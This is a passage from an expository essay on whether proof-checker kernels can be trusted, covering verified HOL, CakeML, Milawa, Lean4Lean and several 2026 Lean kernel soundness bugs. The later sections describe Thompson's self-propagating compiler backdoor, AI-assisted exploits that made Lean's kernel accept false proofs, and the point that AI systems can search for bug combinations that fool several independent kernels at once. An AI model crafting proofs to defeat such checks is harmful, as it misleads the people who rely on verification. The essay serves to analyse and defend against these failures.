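Both proofs interpret each type as a set and each expression as an element of a set, and show that the ten rules of inference derive only truths from truths. Without the axiom of infinity, the type of individuals needs only one element. Every type is then finite (there are four functions from truth values to truth values, for instance), and full HOL provides an infinite set that can hold them all. With the axiom of infinity, the types include numbers, sets of numbers, sets of such sets and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold all of these, so Harrison added the axiom I, which states that one exists. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists.

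Neither theorem should reassure someone who doubts HOL's axioms, since both proofs take place in systems that contain them. The theorems are more informative about the program, because Harrison copied the kernel's functions into HOL almost line by line and proved that these copies behave correctly, rather than verifying an abstract list of rules. He had worried most about the function that substitutes types and renames variables when their names clash. Almost all the programming errors found in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming, and they led to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. The theorem about the weaker logic therefore covers them too.

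Harrison calls his model of the kernel imperfect. It left out the rules for making definitions and did not fully describe how the programming language behaves. In particular, he knew that the language let a program alter a string after creating it, so other code could tamper with expressions the kernel was supposed to protect.

HOL Light might also have accepted Harrison's proof because of the kind of bug the proof was meant to rule out. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug never seen elsewhere would affect this particular proof. He also pointed out that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a checker with a similar logic but a very different implementation.

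### From the rules to a working program

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added the rules for definitions and extended the verification to a program that can run. They worked in HOL4, another checker for HOL, and proceeded in three stages:

1. They proved that the rules of HOL lead only from truths to truths.
2. They wrote a kernel as a set of mathematical functions, closely following HOL Light's code, and proved that it creates only theorems that the rules allow.
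3. An automatic translator turned these functions into a program in CakeML, a programming language whose behaviour has an exact definition in HOL. For each function, the translator also produced a proof that the program computes it correctly.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if there is a universe of sets that satisfies Zermelo's axioms and contains an infinite set, then HOL is consistent and stays consistent however many definitions users add. The existence of that universe is a hypothesis of the theorem, not a new axiom of HOL. The first stage of the proof, which shows that the rules preserve truth in every structure, needs less because it does not have to show that any structure satisfies the axioms. They compare this stage to the textbook proof that the rules of ordinary logic are sound, which nobody thinks Gödel's theorem rules out.

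The work also uncovered several mistakes in an early-1990s formal description of HOL's meaning. That description was written in a machine-checkable language, but nobody had tried to prove anything about it.

HOL4 is unverified, so one might ask what we gain by using it to verify a simpler checker. Kumar and colleagues reply that other programs can check the exported proofs, so we still have to trust something, but it need not be HOL4.

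### Compilers and hardware

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a computer runs. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts the code for both tricks into the result. The attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source, and it will survive in the machine code of every later version. A compiler could insert a fault into a proof kernel in the same way, and reading the kernel's 400 lines would not reveal it.

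One defence is to verify the compiler. Kumar (2016) describes a verified compiler for CakeML and a HOL kernel designed to run on it. HOL4 can also run this compiler on the compiler's own source code by logical deduction, so no other compiler has to translate that code, but an ordinary compiler translated HOL4 itself.

Jared Davis built Milawa, a proof checker for a fairly simple logic. He and Magnus Myreen then proved in HOL4 that the machine code that runs Milawa prints only theorems that are true in the intended sense. The proof needed no extra assumption about sets because, as Kumar and colleagues explain, Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL. For anyone who accepts HOL, the proof covers both the logic and the program, but it cannot show that a particular processor follows its specification.

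Errors do occur in the unverified layers that verified code runs on. An April 2026 post on kirancodes.me described a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program verified in Lean. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

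*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) presents a very short "proof" of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. The fault was in a function for cutting up strings, not in the kernel. Lean allows a proof to cite the output of compiled code, and anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust the compiler and the runtime as well as the kernel.

### Checkers that approve their replacements

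Milawa can replace its proof checker with a new version after the old version checks a proof that every theorem the new one would accept can also be proved under the old rules. The new version may be much faster, but it proves no new theorems, so the change is conservative. Löb's theorem does not prevent the switch, because Milawa does not have to prove "if I prove φ, then φ". The switch is built into the program, and the proof in HOL4 shows that it is safe.

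Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, suggest requiring a proof that the new version is *sound* instead. The new version could then prove theorems that the old one couldn't. They built a tool for this that takes a sentence φ and proves in HOL4 that if HOL proves φ, then φ. Because of Löb's theorem, the tool needs an extra assumption, that there is an inaccessible cardinal, which is more than the consistency of HOL requires. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Kumar had already shown that a model of set theory inside HOL yields a model of HOL. The inaccessible cardinal provides the model of set theory. The tool then proves that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside.

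The tool works even when φ is false, in which case the result amounts to "HOL does not prove φ". But if a proof that HOL accepts assumes an inaccessible cardinal, we must assume a second, larger one outside the proof. In general, reflecting on proofs that use n of these cardinals requires n + 1, so a system can trust only proofs that use fewer cardinals than it assumes, just as agents at the levels above PA could trust only those at lower levels.

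To avoid fixing the length of the chain in advance, Fallenstein and Kumar use a variable t, much like κ in parametric polymorphism. They imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself. It installs a new version v only if it has a HOL proof of this statement:

For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then v and all the versions it permits are safe for t updates.

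Suppose there are t + 1 such cardinals. By reflection, v is safe for t updates, so the original system, which needs one update to install v, is safe for t + 1. The designers of v can use the same argument for its successors, because each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to cover. To conclude that the system is safe forever, we have to assume that there are t nested cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar left building such a self-modifying system to future work.

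### Rocq and Lean

In Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel has to compute. For example, it may have to determine that "a list of length 2 + 2" and "a list of length 4" are the same type.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, includes a checker for Rocq that its developers wrote and proved correct in Rocq. Their proof assumes normalisation, the principle that every computation in Rocq ends. They could not expect to prove normalisation in Rocq because it implies that Rocq is consistent. If every computation ends, any proof of a contradiction could be reduced to a simplest form, and one can show that no simplest form proves a contradiction. The assumption serves the same purpose as Harrison's axiom I.

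*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that MetaCoq also assumed, rather than proved, that Rocq's guard checker works. This part of the kernel rejects recursive definitions that might run forever, and past mistakes in it had made the system unsound. The assumption therefore concerns the checker's correctness as well as the logic's consistency.

Carneiro could not assume normalisation for Lean, meaning that every computation ends, because Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand had found one that doesn't. Lean4Lean, his checker for Lean written in Lean, stops after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It checked Mathlib in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

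Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC is consistent with n inaccessible cardinals for every n. Lean 4 has since added features that the proof does not directly cover. He also found an error in his earlier proof that an expression has essentially only one type. The consistency result survives because it can be proved another way, but he needs some version of this property, which was still a conjecture in 2024, to show that Lean4Lean follows the rules. There were therefore fairly good grounds for trusting Lean's logic, but no finished proof that the checker implements it correctly.

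### Kernel errors in 2026

Lean's release notes for 22 July (Lean 2026) report that Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The method worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. It did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

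A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

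skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length the developers' account of how this happened. When a type definition contained a parameter that its components never used, the official kernel failed to check what the user had supplied for that parameter. Nanoda did check it, but an unrelated bug made nanoda wrongly accept a certain expression. The proof put that expression where the official kernel did not check. Lean's ordinary user interface would have caught the mistake, but the proof went straight to the kernel. The developers released a fix within days and called the error a fault in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory.

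A finished verification of the kernel should exclude this kind of fault, but Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had copied the relevant part from the official kernel. Lean's page about Lean4Lean describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

The reverse happened in another case that summer. According to Lean's release notes, the official kernel and nanoda both accepted a false proof that relied on an ill-formed type, while the developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have the bug. Machine Logic's blog post on the Collatz case, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other checkers.

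### When several checkers agree

Lean's developers run a website where anyone can submit a kernel, and they argue that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. Agreement is harder to interpret. *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of TPTP seminar notes, describes an arrangement in which every system checks the others' proofs. It concludes, "Either they're all wrong or all right", but the checks can't establish which.

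The value of agreement between two kernels depends on whether the faulty proofs are accidental or deliberate. Suppose, for illustration, that each kernel accepts one in a hundred of the faulty proofs people submit by accident. If their errors are independent, both accept only one in ten thousand. This calculation does not apply to someone looking for a faulty proof that both will accept, because they can study the two programs and combine a bug in one with a bug in the other. Lean's developers point out that the July bug made such combinations possible.

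This also weakens Harrison's argument that an unknown bug is unlikely to turn up in exactly the wrong proof. The argument is reasonable for honest mistakes, but AI systems can now search for such bugs deliberately. Even so, it is harder to get an invalid proof past two independent kernels than past one. The Collatz proof needed a separate bug in each, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected it.

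### Does accepting a proof require trusting the whole computer?

The regress could continue from the checker to the compiler, the processor and finally physics. Pedro Sánchez Terraf raised this last step on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Computers depend on physical laws, and a mathematical model of those laws may need a system stronger than PA. In that case, using a weak system to reason about proofs might be pointless, since anyone who trusts the computer would already be assuming a strong one.

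Chow (2022), in *Very weak metatheories*, replies that this confuses formal axioms, whose strength we can compare, with what he calls "demonic assumptions", which have no consistency strength. Examples of the latter are that no demon is deceiving us and that no cosmic ray changed the computer's result. To accept a checked proof, we need only assume that one particular run of the computer went as expected. He compares this to working out 34 + 47 = 81 on paper, where we rely on our eyes and memory, and perhaps on a little arithmetic, but not on any claim about infinitely many numbers.

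Chow's reply also limits how far we have to follow the regress of checkers. To believe that a file contains a proof in W, we need the checker to be right only about that file, so we don't need a theorem that it is right about every file. We can test its result by running a different program on a different machine. But "as expected" has to mean that the run applied the rules of W correctly. When Lean accepted the Collatz proof, the processor presumably executed the program exactly as written, but the program was missing a check.

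A general proof of correctness is still useful to people who will check thousands of proofs. If one run of HOL4 establishes that a kernel follows its rules, and HOL is consistent, we can rely on every later run of that kernel as long as the compiler and the hardware work.

A correct run shows only that W proves the theorem. To conclude that the theorem is true, we also need W to be consistent or 1-consistent, depending on the kind of sentence, and we can't determine that by inspecting the computer.
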